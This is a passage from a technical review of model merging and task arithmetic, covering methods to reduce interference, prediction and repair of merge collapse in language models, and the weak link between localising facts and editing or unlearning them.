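F_jj = average of (∂ log p(y|x)/∂θ_j)²,

where x is an input from the task and y is a label sampled from the model's own predictions. The program ranks the weights by F_jj and sets a mask c_j to 1 for the least sensitive ones and 0 for the rest. Each training step is then

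θ ← θ − γ(c ⊙ ∇L),

where γ is the step size and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so weights with c_j = 0 never move. The best results came from training between 1% and 10% of the weights.

This helps other tasks only if the same weights are unimportant to them. To check, the team found the 10% of weights least important for one task, deleted them, and tested the model on all eight tasks. On ViT-L/14, accuracy stayed between 94% and 105% of its original value, whichever task they had used to choose the weights. The range was wider on ViT-B/32, from 85% to 118%.

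The low sensitivity also helps because gradients tend to stay nearly constant during training where outputs barely respond to a weight, so the network behaves more linearly without explicit linearisation. Each of these weights hardly affects any output, but Iurada and colleagues argue that many of them together can still help with the new task. Presumably training aligns their effects so that they add up on the new task's inputs, while on other inputs they largely cancel.

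In tests, specialists trained with TaLoS mostly performed about as well as the base model on unrelated tasks. The car specialist's accuracy on each of the other seven tasks was between 96% and 116% of the base model's. The digit tasks were an exception, since the handwritten-digit specialist kept only 60% of the base model's accuracy on house numbers. After task addition on ViT-B/32, TaLoS reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for linearised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 with TaLoS took 12 minutes, including the selection of weights, compared with 41 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning and 55 for the linearised version.

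Most of the weights that TaLoS selected in ViT-B/32 belonged to attention blocks. Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, use a simpler rule and train only the four attention matrices in each layer. When they linearised the resulting specialists after training, accuracy fell less than for fully fine-tuned ones, so attention-only training seems closer to linear. Its accuracy after addition on ViT-B/32 was 78.4%, compared with 76.3% for linearised and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the language model Flan-T5-base, attention-only training took about 10 minutes, compared with 18 for ordinary and 41 for linearised fine-tuning.

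It is less clear that attention is the reason. When Jin and colleagues also trained the MLP blocks' weights and all the biases, the merged model still scored 77.8%, nearly eight points above ordinary fine-tuning. That version froze little besides the embeddings and normalisation layers, so most of the gain may come from freezing those parts or from some other difference in the training set-up.

### Making the updates orthogonal

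OrthoReg, the penalty from *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, shapes the geometry of each update. If ΔW is the change to one weight matrix, OrthoReg adds

λ Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

to the training error, where the sum runs over the layers. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are at right angles to one another and have length 1. It needs no data from other tasks, and the finished model runs at its normal speed.

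The penalty applies to each task's update separately, but interference happens between tasks. The paper argues that updates with this structure will also tend to be nearly orthogonal to each other, and it found smaller cosines between the task vectors on ViT-B/16. But the penalty does not guarantee this, because two tasks with identical updates could both satisfy it perfectly. The proof also assumes that the gradients on a task's inputs line up with that task's vector. Hidekel and Raviv's measurements cast doubt on that assumption, because the cosine between task vectors barely predicted interference.

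OrthoReg improved results with every kind of training in the paper's addition tests. On ViT-B/32, it raised the merged model's accuracy from 70.3% to 73.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and from 78.1% to 80.9% with attention-only fine-tuning.

Normalised accuracy rose far more, from 77.6% to 93.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, but mostly because the single-task models used for comparison were less accurate with the penalty. The figures imply that these models averaged about 91% without it and 78% with it, while the merged model improved by three points. The paper therefore overstates the result when it treats normalised accuracy around 100% as a near-total absence of interference.

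### Copying a linearised model

DELTA, the method of Sommariva and colleagues, trains a linearised teacher model alongside an ordinary student model that learns to imitate it. Developers deploy only the student, so inference takes no more compute than usual.

Both models train on the task, with a penalty on what the team calls representation drift:

τᵀGτ, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over a reference dataset.

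J(x) is a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's final-layer features at θ0. Multiplying out shows that τᵀGτ is the average of ‖J(x)τ‖² over the reference data, which is the mean squared leak. Sommariva and colleagues call the penalty "curvature-aware" because G is often used to approximate the curvature of the training error. But G contains only first derivatives of the network, so the penalty penalises the leak, not the Hessian's interaction term.

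For images, the reference data are a 15% sample of ImageNet-21k, a very large and varied collection, so the developer needs no data from the other tasks. G has one row and one column for every weight, so the program uses a compact approximation for each layer.

At each step, the program also picks a random number α between 0.5 and 1. It trains the student so that its final-layer features at weights θ0 + ατ_S match those of the linearised teacher at θ0 + ατ_T, where τ_S and τ_T are the two models' task vectors. Matching at many values of α trains the student to respond almost linearly as its task vector grows or shrinks. Training takes three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and uses twice the memory.

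### The repairs on one benchmark

Sommariva and colleagues ran most of these methods themselves, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows these results in per cent, using the best merge coefficient for each method. For T5-Base, a language model, they merged specialists for six datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Addition, ViT-B/32 | Normalised, ViT-B/32 | Addition, ViT-L/14 | Addition, T5-Base | Forgetting, ViT-B/32 |
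|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.5 | 80.4 | 84.5 | 78.2 | 20.4 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 78.9 | 89.8 | 88.0 | 76.4 | 9.3 |
| TaLoS | 77.9 | 87.7 | 84.7 | 76.7 | 18.4 |
| Attention only | 78.2 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 76.7 | 16.7 |
| τ-Jacobian penalty | 85.6 | 98.2 | 91.1 | 82.5 | 3.0 |
| DELTA | 88.3 | 98.3 | 92.7 | 82.4 | 9.6 |

The two methods that penalise the leak clearly do best at addition. DELTA's higher accuracy on images comes from its better specialists, since its normalised accuracy on ViT-B/32 is almost the same as that of the τ-Jacobian penalty. The τ-Jacobian penalty remains well ahead at forgetting. Unlike DELTA, it also has the advantage of using inputs from the tasks that the team later merges.

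TaLoS does worse here than in the paper that introduced it, where it reached 88.4% for addition on ViT-L/14 and 11.0% for forgetting on ViT-B/32. Sommariva and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

OrthoReg is missing from the table, but a rough comparison is possible because its paper reports attention-only results close to those above. Adding OrthoReg to the attention-only method gave 80.9% on ViT-B/32 and 90.4% on ViT-L/14, both lower than the results for the τ-Jacobian penalty and DELTA.

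### How much of the interference comes from curvature

Curvature accounts for roughly a third of the lost accuracy in the τ-Jacobian experiments. On ViT-B/32, Yoshida and colleagues report a normalised accuracy of 78.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, 85.0% for linearised fine-tuning and 97.6% when they also penalised the leak. Removing curvature recovered 7.0 of the 22 missing points, and penalising the leak recovered another 12.6. The same calculation gives a third for both larger models. The share is larger in the figures from Sommariva and colleagues, at nearly half on ViT-B/32 and half on ViT-L/14.

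However, these shares depend on the order of the repairs. When Sommariva and colleagues kept DELTA's drift penalty but removed the teacher, the student was less linear but merged almost as well as with the full method. Keeping the teacher and dropping the penalty also beat ordinary fine-tuning, but by less. So if the leak is fixed first, little of the interference is left to attribute to curvature.

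This makes sense if shared features cause both problems. The earlier network, which had a separate feature for each task, showed no leak and no interaction, even though its output was non-linear in the weights. When tasks share features, curvature makes the resulting interference worse. On this reading, non-linear training amplifies interference but is not its root cause, and the best methods work mainly by preventing each task's changes from affecting other inputs.

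Most of this evidence comes from CLIP image classifiers, usually on the same eight tasks. Linearisation helps less reliably in language models. For T5-Large, Iurada and colleagues found that linearised fine-tuning lowered accuracy after addition from 75.4% to 69.4% and normalised accuracy from 85.3% to 79.0%, but made almost no difference to forgetting. In the table above, linearisation also lowered the accuracy of T5-Base. Jin and colleagues found the opposite for Flan-T5-base, where the average over seven tasks rose from 73.2% to 77.8%.

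Penalising the leak has worked better on text. Yoshida and colleagues merged T5-small models fine-tuned on four language tasks, and the merged model's accuracy was 73.0% with linearised fine-tuning alone and 82.7% with the penalty added. When they subtracted a vector for toxic writing from GPT-2, the share of toxic outputs fell from 1.3% to 0.9% with linearised fine-tuning alone and to 0.4% with the penalty.

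The largest model in any of these tests, Llama-3.2-1B, has about a billion weights. Sommariva and colleagues trained one vector for helpfulness and another for verbosity, then varied the strength of the verbosity vector. Their distilled model matched the linearised model's trade-off between the two qualities, as scored by a separate reward model. But they used the linearised teacher without the drift penalty, so the experiment did not test the part of DELTA that mattered most for merging image classifiers.

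## Merging language models: when it fails and whether the weights predict it

Merged CLIP models lose some accuracy but still classify images far better than chance, whereas merged language models sometimes stop working almost completely. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, averaged the task vectors of a mathematics model and a coding model, both derived from Qwen2.5-7B, and added half of that average to the base model. The merged model solved 22.0% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, compared with 82.8% for the base model and more than 81% for each specialist. Developers normally discover such a failure only after building and testing the merged model, but the task vectors are available beforehand, so several teams have looked for warning signs in them.

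### Removing conflicts between task vectors

TIES and DARE, two popular alternatives to plain addition, both set some entries of the task vectors to zero before combining them. TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the smallest entries of each vector. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately, picks the sign with the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign. If three vectors change a weight by 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the plain average is 0.2, while TIES gives 0.4.

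DARE (Yu et al., 2024) deletes a random share of each vector's entries and scales up the rest. If it deletes 90%, it multiplies the rest by ten, so each entry keeps its original value on average. Two vectors thinned this way are less likely to change the same weight. But at 90% deletion, each vector also becomes about 3.2 times as long (the square root of ten), and longer vectors raise the loss more because the loss is curved.

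Neither TIES nor DARE brought the merged mathematics and coding model up to the base model's performance. With TIES, the merged model solved 67.2% of the GSM8K problems, still almost 16 points below the base model. DARE's update was 2.85 times as long as the one from plain averaging, and its merged model averaged 30.0% over six benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for plain averaging and 68.0% for the base model.

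### Better specialists, worse merges

How long the specialists train can matter as much as how they are merged. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on the usual eight image tasks and T5-Base on seven language tasks, for between 2 and 2,048 steps. They merged specialists trained for the same number of steps and retuned the merge coefficient each time, so a badly chosen coefficient cannot explain the results. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

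| | 256 steps | 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Image specialists | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| Merged by TIES | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| Merged by DARE | 72.6 | 69.6 |
| Language specialists | 78.2 | 81.9 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 73.7 | 70.1 |
| Merged by TIES | 75.7 | 72.2 |

Longer training improved the specialists but made the merged models two to four points worse. On the language tasks, task arithmetic with the short runs beat TIES with the long ones. The decline was larger with LoRA specialists. On the image tasks, TIES reached 66.9% with LoRA specialists trained for 128 steps and 50.7% with those trained for 2,048. With full fine-tuning, plain averaging hardly deteriorated, perhaps because it gives each of the eight vectors a coefficient of only 1/8, which keeps the interaction term small. But it was the weakest method, at about 66% on images and 65% on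 language.

Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to memorised examples. They rated each training image's difficulty by the model's error on it after 32 steps. The model learned the easy images quickly, and after 100 steps the hardest tenth accounted for more than half of the remaining error. To test whether the model was memorising these hard images, they trained 40 models per dataset, each time leaving out a different random selection of images. An image's memorisation score is the average confidence in its correct label among models trained on it, minus the average among models trained without it. This score rose from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048 for hard images, but never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones.

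Merging then lost much of what the specialists had memorised. Among the training images that a specialist classified correctly and the merged model got wrong, more than half came from the hardest 30%. On this account, late training changes the weights to fit a few odd examples, and these changes help little after merging and disturb the other tasks.

The first half of this account is well supported, but the second half is less certain. When Horoi and colleagues removed the hardest 1, 2, 5 and 10% of examples from the training data, the merged models got worse. If fitting these odd examples were simply harmful, removing them should have helped. The team concludes that good merging requires some memorisation.

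Their measurements of the task vectors suggest a plainer cause, which is that long training moves the weights further. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the share of weights that two tasks changed in opposite directions rose only from 7.8% to 8.0%, while the mean squared change grew more than sixfold. (The paper calls this second quantity variance, but computes it around zero, so it measures how far the specialists moved rather than how much they disagreed.)

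Adding weights together may be only part of the problem. Horoi and colleagues also kept LoRA adapters as separate modules, with a router that chose which modules handled each input. Starting from the long-trained adapters still lowered the score by about 2 points, even after further joint training.

For T5, the remedy was to stop training early, which takes little compute and produced both good specialists and a good merge. The team stopped training each specialist once its accuracy on held-out data stopped improving, which took 485 steps on average, with large differences between tasks. These specialists averaged 82.3%, as good as any of the long-trained ones, and TIES merged them into a model that scored 76.9%.

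### Tasks that fail with every method

Some losses are much larger than a few points. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, define the merging loss on a task as

merged model's score / specialist's score − 1,

so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%. They took 64 public LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, drew 25 random groups of eight, and merged each group. In about two thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30%. Only one group stayed within 10% of its specialists.

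They also fine-tuned several model families on eight standard language tasks. With four of the five merging methods, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging film reviews fell only from 96.0% to about 94%, but its accuracy on WNLI, a yes-or-no test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 78.9% to between 17% and 23%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, all five methods scored exactly 63.2%, which suggests that the merged models gave the same answer to nearly every pair.

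A statistical test found very large differences between tasks (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶) and no significant difference between merging methods (p = 0.575). Cao and colleagues infer that failure depends on the tasks and not on the method, which is a little too strong. On Llama-3.1-8B, DARE lost 66% on average, while plain averaging lost 22%. For the 25 adapter groups, they compared only plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. A safer conclusion is that the choice of tasks mattered more than the method, and that none of these methods prevented the worst tasks from failing.

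Next they asked what distinguishes the combinations that fail. They merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists and tested four measures of conflict between task vectors:

- the share of weights with opposite signs
- the size of the conflicting changes relative to the size of both vectors
- the size of the overall difference between the vectors, again relative to their size
- the cosine between the vectors

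None of these correlated significantly with the merging loss for any method.

A measure based on the specialists' activations predicted the loss better. Cao and colleagues ran every specialist on the same inputs, five from each task, and measured the distance between their hidden states at the last layer. This distance correlated significantly with the loss for every method except DARE. The paper reports only p-values, but the correlations can be roughly estimated from them because there were 28 pairs. The lowest p-value for hidden states, 0.001, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, and the lowest for any weight measure, 0.085, to about 0.33. Hidden states were therefore a moderately good predictor, and the weights may still be weakly related to the loss.

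The team also used hidden states to choose which tasks to merge. In one adapter group, they replaced the task whose hidden states were least similar to the others', and the group's worst loss fell from 70.8% to 17.8% with one replacement and 19.1% with another. However, they had removed the task that collapsed, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

### What the hidden-state bound says

Cao and colleagues back up this finding with a theorem. Let Δ be the largest distance between two specialists' hidden states (the root mean square over inputs), and let d be the number of entries in a hidden state. The distortion of a merged model is the mean squared distance between its hidden states and those of whichever specialist it matches worst. According to the paper's introduction, no weighted average of the specialists can have a distortion below

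Δ² · d / (2(d + 1)).

This cannot be a minimum when d exceeds 1, because a merged model whose hidden states lie exactly halfway between those of two specialists has lower distortion. It is Δ/2 away from each specialist, so its distortion is Δ²/4. The formula gives Δ²/4 when d is 1, but Δ²/3 when d is 2 and almost Δ²/2 when d is in the thousands.

The theorem later in the same paper correctly gives the formula as an upper bound, so some weighted average has at most this much distortion. The lower bound is Δ²/4. The upper bound comes from Heinrich Jung's 1901 result on the smallest ball enclosing a set of points. If three specialists sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length Δ, the centre is Δ/√3 from each corner, so the distortion is Δ²/3, the formula's value for d = 2. Eight specialists span at most seven dimensions, so their upper bound is 7/16 of Δ², however wide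 the network is.

Even the corrected theorem explains little about collapse. The ceiling holds only if averaging the weights also averages the hidden states. Cao and colleagues derive this from linear mode connectivity, the assumption that every weighted average of the specialists has a low training error. But a low error does not make hidden states linear in the weights. And if every average had a low error on all the tasks, no merge would collapse.

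The floor needs no such assumption, but it concerns distortion measured on inputs from every task, while a merged model has to match the car specialist only on pictures of cars. Even with perfect weight disentanglement, the car and digit specialists would have different hidden states on a picture of a car, because only the car specialist was trained on such pictures. Δ could therefore be large without any interference.

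### A warning score based on size

Lee and colleagues returned to the weights, but they used a measure that depends on how large the changes are. For each weight, they calculate the variance of the change across the K specialists:

I = (mean of the squared changes) − (square of the mean change).

If two specialists change a weight by 3 and −1 thousandths, the mean is 1, the mean square is 5 and I is 4. If both change it by 3, I is zero. With Ī for the average over all the merged weights, the score is

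c √(Ī / K).

Here c multiplies the averaged task vector, so each vector's merge coefficient is c/K. By default, c is 1/K. The formula models each specialist's change as a shared signal plus independent noise. Averaging K specialists divides the variance of the noise by K, and multiplying by c scales the noise's standard deviation by c.

The team scored 22 merges of two to eight specialists from four model families. They first shrank the task vectors to the length of the shortest one and left the attention weights at their base values. They call a merge destructive if its average over six benchmarks is more than 10 points below the base model's, or if its perplexity exceeds 100. Seven merges were destructive, and the other fifteen came within a point of the base model or beat it. Five of the seven destructive merges scored above a threshold of 0.0019, and none of the other fifteen did.

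The table shows six of these merges, with scores in thousandths and accuracy in per cent. Cancellation is the share of the variance that comes from changes with opposite signs.

| Specialists merged | Score | Cancellation | Base model | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B maths, code | 4.25 | 0.29 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B maths, finance | 0.65 | 0.04 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B code, code with instruction training | 0.19 | 0.01 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
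| DeepSeek-7B maths, chat | 0.23 | 0.35 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B maths, code, instructions | 0.04 | 0.44 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, eight specialists | 0.003 | 0.72 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

Sign conflict, which TIES is designed to remove, is a misleading warning because it tends to be higher in harmless merges. In a random pair of one destructive and one harmless merge, the destructive one has the higher cancellation only a quarter of the time. The eight specialists in the last row conflict most, but their changes are so small that the conflict has little effect. The fifth row adds a third specialist to the mathematics and coding models from the first row. This made the merge harmless, apparently because the third model's task vector was short and the team shrank the other two to match.

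The two missed failures suggest that variance is not quite the right quantity either. The two coding models in the third row have nearly identical task vectors, so the variance between them is tiny, and the merged model is close to the base model plus half of one coding model's changes to the MLP layers. It still collapsed, and conflict between tasks can hardly be the reason. Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the variance in their formula with the mean squared change, which measures the length of the task vectors rather than the disagreement between them. This score predicted collapse better, separating all 22 merges correctly with a wide gap between those that collapsed and those that didn't.

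The original score still did well when tested on new merges. Lee and colleagues fixed the threshold after nine merges, then forecast the outcomes of fourteen more and got twelve right. Calling every merge harmless would have been right for nine of the fourteen. The test is less varied than it looks, because five of the six destructive merges between public models involve a Qwen coding model.

Their best evidence is a controlled experiment in which they continued pre-training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web pages to make one specialist and on biomedical abstracts to make another. After a billion tokens each, the pair scored 0.70 thousandths and merging them was harmless, with the merged model at 55.4% against 56.1% for the base model. They then trained both for about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each specialist got better at predicting text from its own field, but the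 score rose to 5.19 thousandths and the merged model fell to 35.8%, as they had forecast. The tasks and the merging method stayed the same, so longer or faster training was enough to make the merge destructive.

### What the repair restores

For merges above the threshold, Lee and colleagues propose a repair called PRISM. It averages the task vectors first and then removes most of the average. In each layer it calculates

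λ = σ √(2 ln n),

where σ² is the layer's average variance and n is its number of weights. It sets every entry smaller than λ to zero and moves the others towards zero by λ. With 100 million weights, λ is about six times σ, so almost nothing survives. A further rule keeps at least 0.1% of the entries in each matrix, and in the mathematics and coding merge this rule, not λ, determined how many entries survived in every layer.

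PRISM raised that merge from 22.0% to 81.4% on GSM8K and brought all five merges that exceeded the threshold to within half a point of their base models. It did this mostly by undoing the merge, leaving an update only 2.2% as long as the plain average. Shrinking the whole average to that length, without selecting any entries, worked equally well on the six benchmarks. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the repaired model scored 30.2%, below the base model's 38.2% and the mathematics specialist's 53.6%.

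The choice of entries did help a little with code. In one evaluation, the repaired model solved 65.9% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 62.8% for the base model and 62.2% for the uniformly shrunken merge. PRISM did not repair the two collapses that the score had missed, because it leaves a merge unchanged when cancellation is below 0.1.

### Interference that depends on the prompt

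Benchmarks can also miss interference in a merged model that seems to work. Zhu and colleagues studied this with the measure described earlier, which compares the merged model with a prediction that adds up the two vectors' separate effects. With p₀ for the base model's next-token probabilities, and p_A and p_B for those of the models with one task vector each, the predicted probabilities are proportional to

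p_A · p_B / p₀.

For example, suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability. If vector A alone makes the first token three times as likely as the second, and vector B alone makes it twice as likely, then the two together should make it six times as likely. The interaction ratio R is the merged model's average distance from the predicted distribution divided by its average distance from the base model's distribution. Both averages are over 60 prompts of one kind and 36 combinations of merge coefficients. The distances are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are zero for identical distributions.

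In Qwen2.5-1.5B, code interacted more with safety than with mathematics, by about 6 points on code prompts. This difference almost vanished on mathematics prompts. On code prompts it also appeared with full fine-tuning, in Qwen2.5-7B (9.5 points) and in Llama-3.1-8B (4.9 points).

Before training specialists for summarising and translating, the team predicted that both would interact more with safety or instruction-following than with mathematics. All eight comparisons matched this prediction when averaged over six kinds of prompt, but only four did on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts. Simple summaries of the task vectors did not predict which new pairs would interact most.

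The format of a prompt mattered as much as its subject. On a public set of code prompts, the contrast between the two pairs was 6.9 points. When Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction template they had used to train the specialists, the contrast fell to 0.3. They expected the same effect from a chat template the specialists had never seen, but the contrast grew to 12.5 points. A developer who evaluates a merged model only in its training format could therefore miss the interaction. Tests of whether the generated programs ran correctly showed no clear difference between the pairs.

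The companion paper, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, explains why the training template has this effect. The template makes each task vector change the output far more, so the denominator of R grows about thirteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.32. It does not reduce the interaction itself. An interaction of 0.002 would be 8% of the first figure and 0.6% of the second. Under the same template, merging six vectors instead of two raised R from 0.003 to 0.82, so the template does not always hide the interaction.

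The companion paper also tested whether the interaction between the two vectors causes collapse. While running a collapsed merge, it subtracted the interaction from the hidden states, leaving only the sum of the vectors' separate effects. The model performed as badly as before. In a second test, on a 7-billion-weight model, this recovered at most 4% of the lost performance, though only one of the three training runs met the paper's criterion for collapse. The paper concludes that the vectors' separate effects cause the damage. The merge of two nearly identical coding models supports this, since it failed with almost no disagreement between its parts.

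### Why two studies disagree about the weights

Cao and colleagues report that conflict between task vectors barely correlates with failure, while Lee and colleagues forecast failure from the task vectors alone. The two results are compatible because Cao and colleagues did not test the absolute size of the changes. Each of their four measures is a ratio or a cosine, so doubling the length of every task vector would leave all four unchanged but double Lee's score. Lee and colleagues also tried ratios, and those failed to predict collapse too.

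The studies also define failure differently. Cao and colleagues compare a merged model with each specialist on that specialist's own task, whereas Lee and colleagues compare it with the base model on general benchmarks. The repaired mathematics and coding merge is a success by Lee's standard, because its average is 0.2 points below the base model's, but by Cao's formula it has lost 44% of the mathematics specialist's score on MATH-500. A merge that only returned the base model would count as harmless under Lee's standard and might count as a collapse under Cao's.

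Finally, the specialists' weights had probably moved very different distances. The Qwen coding model came from extended pre-training, while Cao's specialists are LoRA adapters and models fine-tuned on single benchmarks. Lee and colleagues did not score Cao's merges, but the eight specialists they fine-tuned themselves scored about 1/600 of the threshold. If Cao's adapters moved a similar distance, the score would class most of Cao's merges as harmless, which might be correct by Lee's definition.

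Dilution, rather than interference, may explain part of the losses that Cao and colleagues report. Averaging eight task vectors leaves each at an eighth of its strength. A task that the base model already does well would survive this, but a task that needs its full vector would suffer even if the other seven had no effect on it. A specialist for a task that needs its full vector would probably also have unusual hidden states, which would produce the correlation that Cao and colleagues found. Dilution alone would explain the scores of about 20% on WNLI only if the base model also tends to give the wrong answer. The disentanglement error would separate dilution from interference, but Cao and colleagues compare their merged models only with specialists at full strength.

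## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell us where to edit?

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that a fact is best changed where the model stores it. The original evidence for ROME was that, on average, tracing located facts in the middle layers and edits worked best there. But these averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it.

### Testing the link one fact at a time

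*Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports this finer comparison for GPT-J, which has 28 layers, using 652 facts from CounterFact that the model could already complete correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect was strongest outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If the best layer to edit were the one where a fact is stored, ROME should do worse on these facts when it edits layer 6, its default for GPT-J.

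For each fact and layer, the team measured how far the edit raised the probability p of the new, false answer, as a share of the greatest possible rise:

edit success = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

If the probability of "Sweden" goes from 20% to 90%, the edit has achieved 70 of a possible 80 percentage points, or 87.5%. The tracing effect is also measured as a share, by dividing the indirect effect of restoring a state by the total effect of the noise. In the earlier "Seattle" example, where restoring one state recovered 30 of the 50 lost percentage points, this share is 60%. The tracing experiments restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time.

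At layer 6, the correlation between edit success and tracing effect was −0.13, so edits tended to work very slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. When the team pooled the ROME edits from all the layers they had tried, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, only 0.1 percentage points more than layer alone.

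ROME doesn't need a carefully chosen layer, despite the 94.7%. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation must come from failures there. At the other layers, success varied too little for any measure to predict much. Tracing also added little in tests where the layer explained less of the variation. On reworded prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the trace raised this to 30.3%. The results were much the same for GPT-2 XL, for ZsRE questions, and for a different way of locating facts, which sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. They also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a link between tracing and editing success should have been easiest to find.

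The best layer on average also depends on the goal. Edits in later layers tended to be less successful at changing the fact, but they disturbed the model's general description of the subject less.

### Making the edit resemble the trace

Perhaps tracing failed to predict editing success because the two tasks are too different. Tracing hides the subject with noise and tries to restore the true answer, while an ordinary edit leaves the subject visible and aims for a false answer. The team therefore designed four other editing problems that are closer to tracing. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model completes with "Spain". The last column of the table shows the largest increase in explained variation from adding tracing results, in percentage points, across four editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five).

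| Editing problem | Subject | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (ordinary editing) | Visible | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Visible | Make the model give the answer it gives under noise | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Visible | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Visible | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Hidden by noise | Make "Spain" more likely | 3.2 |

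Only fact forcing partly restores the link. Fact amplification has the same aim but no added noise, so the noise must account for the difference. This makes sense because the edit, like the restored state in a trace, must now supply information about the subject that the noise has destroyed. In the other four problems, the model can still recognise the subject and retrieve stored information about it.

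Even for fact forcing, the link is weak. With five-layer fine-tuning, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 66.6%. With ROME, they added only 0.3 points. Fact forcing also has little practical use, since no one needs a model to answer "Spain" when the question's subject is hidden.

### How an edit can work away from the fact

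The paper's explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Its hypothesis is: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If layers 16–20 together add 5 units of support for "Spain" to the running sum, an edit at layer 6 that produces 8 units for "Sweden" will outweigh them, though the old contribution may still be there. ROME is well suited to overriding other layers because it optimises the new value against the model's final answer, so the value can compensate for whatever later layers add.

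The team did not test this hypothesis, and they point to a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, because each layer depends on the right input from earlier ones. It is therefore odd that information about a fact can enter the sum at so many different points.

Tracing may also measure where information passes rather than where the model stores it. The paper concludes that tracing and editing address different questions, and it does not reject earlier tracing findings about how models recall facts. The result rules out using tracing to choose which layer to edit, at least in models of up to 6 billion weights with short factual prompts, but leaves open whether facts are stored in particular locations.

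### From a successful edit back to a location

If edits can work in many places, a successful edit is poor evidence that the knowledge was in the place that changed. Wang and Veitch showed how easily such evidence can mislead in their experiment on truthfulness, described earlier. They first tried a simple edit from previous work, both at the 16 selected attention heads and at random sets of the same size. The edit adds to each head's output a multiple of the difference between the head's average activations on truthful and untruthful answers.

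This edit works clearly better at the selected heads than at random ones (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). That is weaker evidence that truthfulness is located there than it seems, because the edit is computed from the same activations used to select the heads. At a head that separates the two kinds of answer badly, the estimated difference is mostly noise, so the edit will be poor even if a better one exists.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit to prefer truthful answers, with a form of LoRA that they could restrict to chosen heads. In each layer it adds

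(aᵀo)Wb

to the running sum. Here o lists the outputs of all the layer's heads, W is the matrix that carries these outputs into the running sum, and training finds the vectors a and b. The entries of b are zero for every head outside the chosen set. The same random heads that had done badly before now did about as well as the selected ones. The selected heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions.

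The restriction limits only where the edit writes. The vector a can still read from every head in the layer, so the single-head edits that worked could draw on information from other heads, which makes their success less surprising. The comparison with random heads is still fair because edits to either set could read from the whole layer. It also means that someone monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching the 16 selected heads could miss a change at other heads that altered the model's answers just as much.

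### Why location might matter more for removal

To replace a fact, an edit only has to make the new answer more likely than the old one. Removing a fact, such as someone's phone number, is harder because the model must also not produce it when a user rephrases the question or trains the model a little further. The fact-erasure test above measured only how likely the old answer was after the edit, so it can't show whether the fact was gone or merely suppressed.

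Suppose the network f = u·v·x starts with u and v at 1, and learning a fact raises u to 1.5, so the output at x = 1 rises from 1 to 1.5. An edit can bring the output back to 1 by returning u to 1 or by lowering v to 2/3. We can't distinguish these two edits by testing the output. But if later training on another task returns v to 1, the fact reappears in the network where we edited v, because its output goes back to 1.5. The output of the network where we edited u stays at 1.

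### Random weights do as well as the right ones

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget particular knowledge and keep the rest. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether it helps to restrict this training to the weights that hold the knowledge. They tried to make two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, forget a tenth of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. Their unit of location was the value vector, the weights that one MLP neuron uses to write to the running sum.

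More forgetting usually means less retention, so a comparison at one arbitrary point can favour either method. Lee and colleagues mixed the weights of each unlearned model with those of the original in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area is better.

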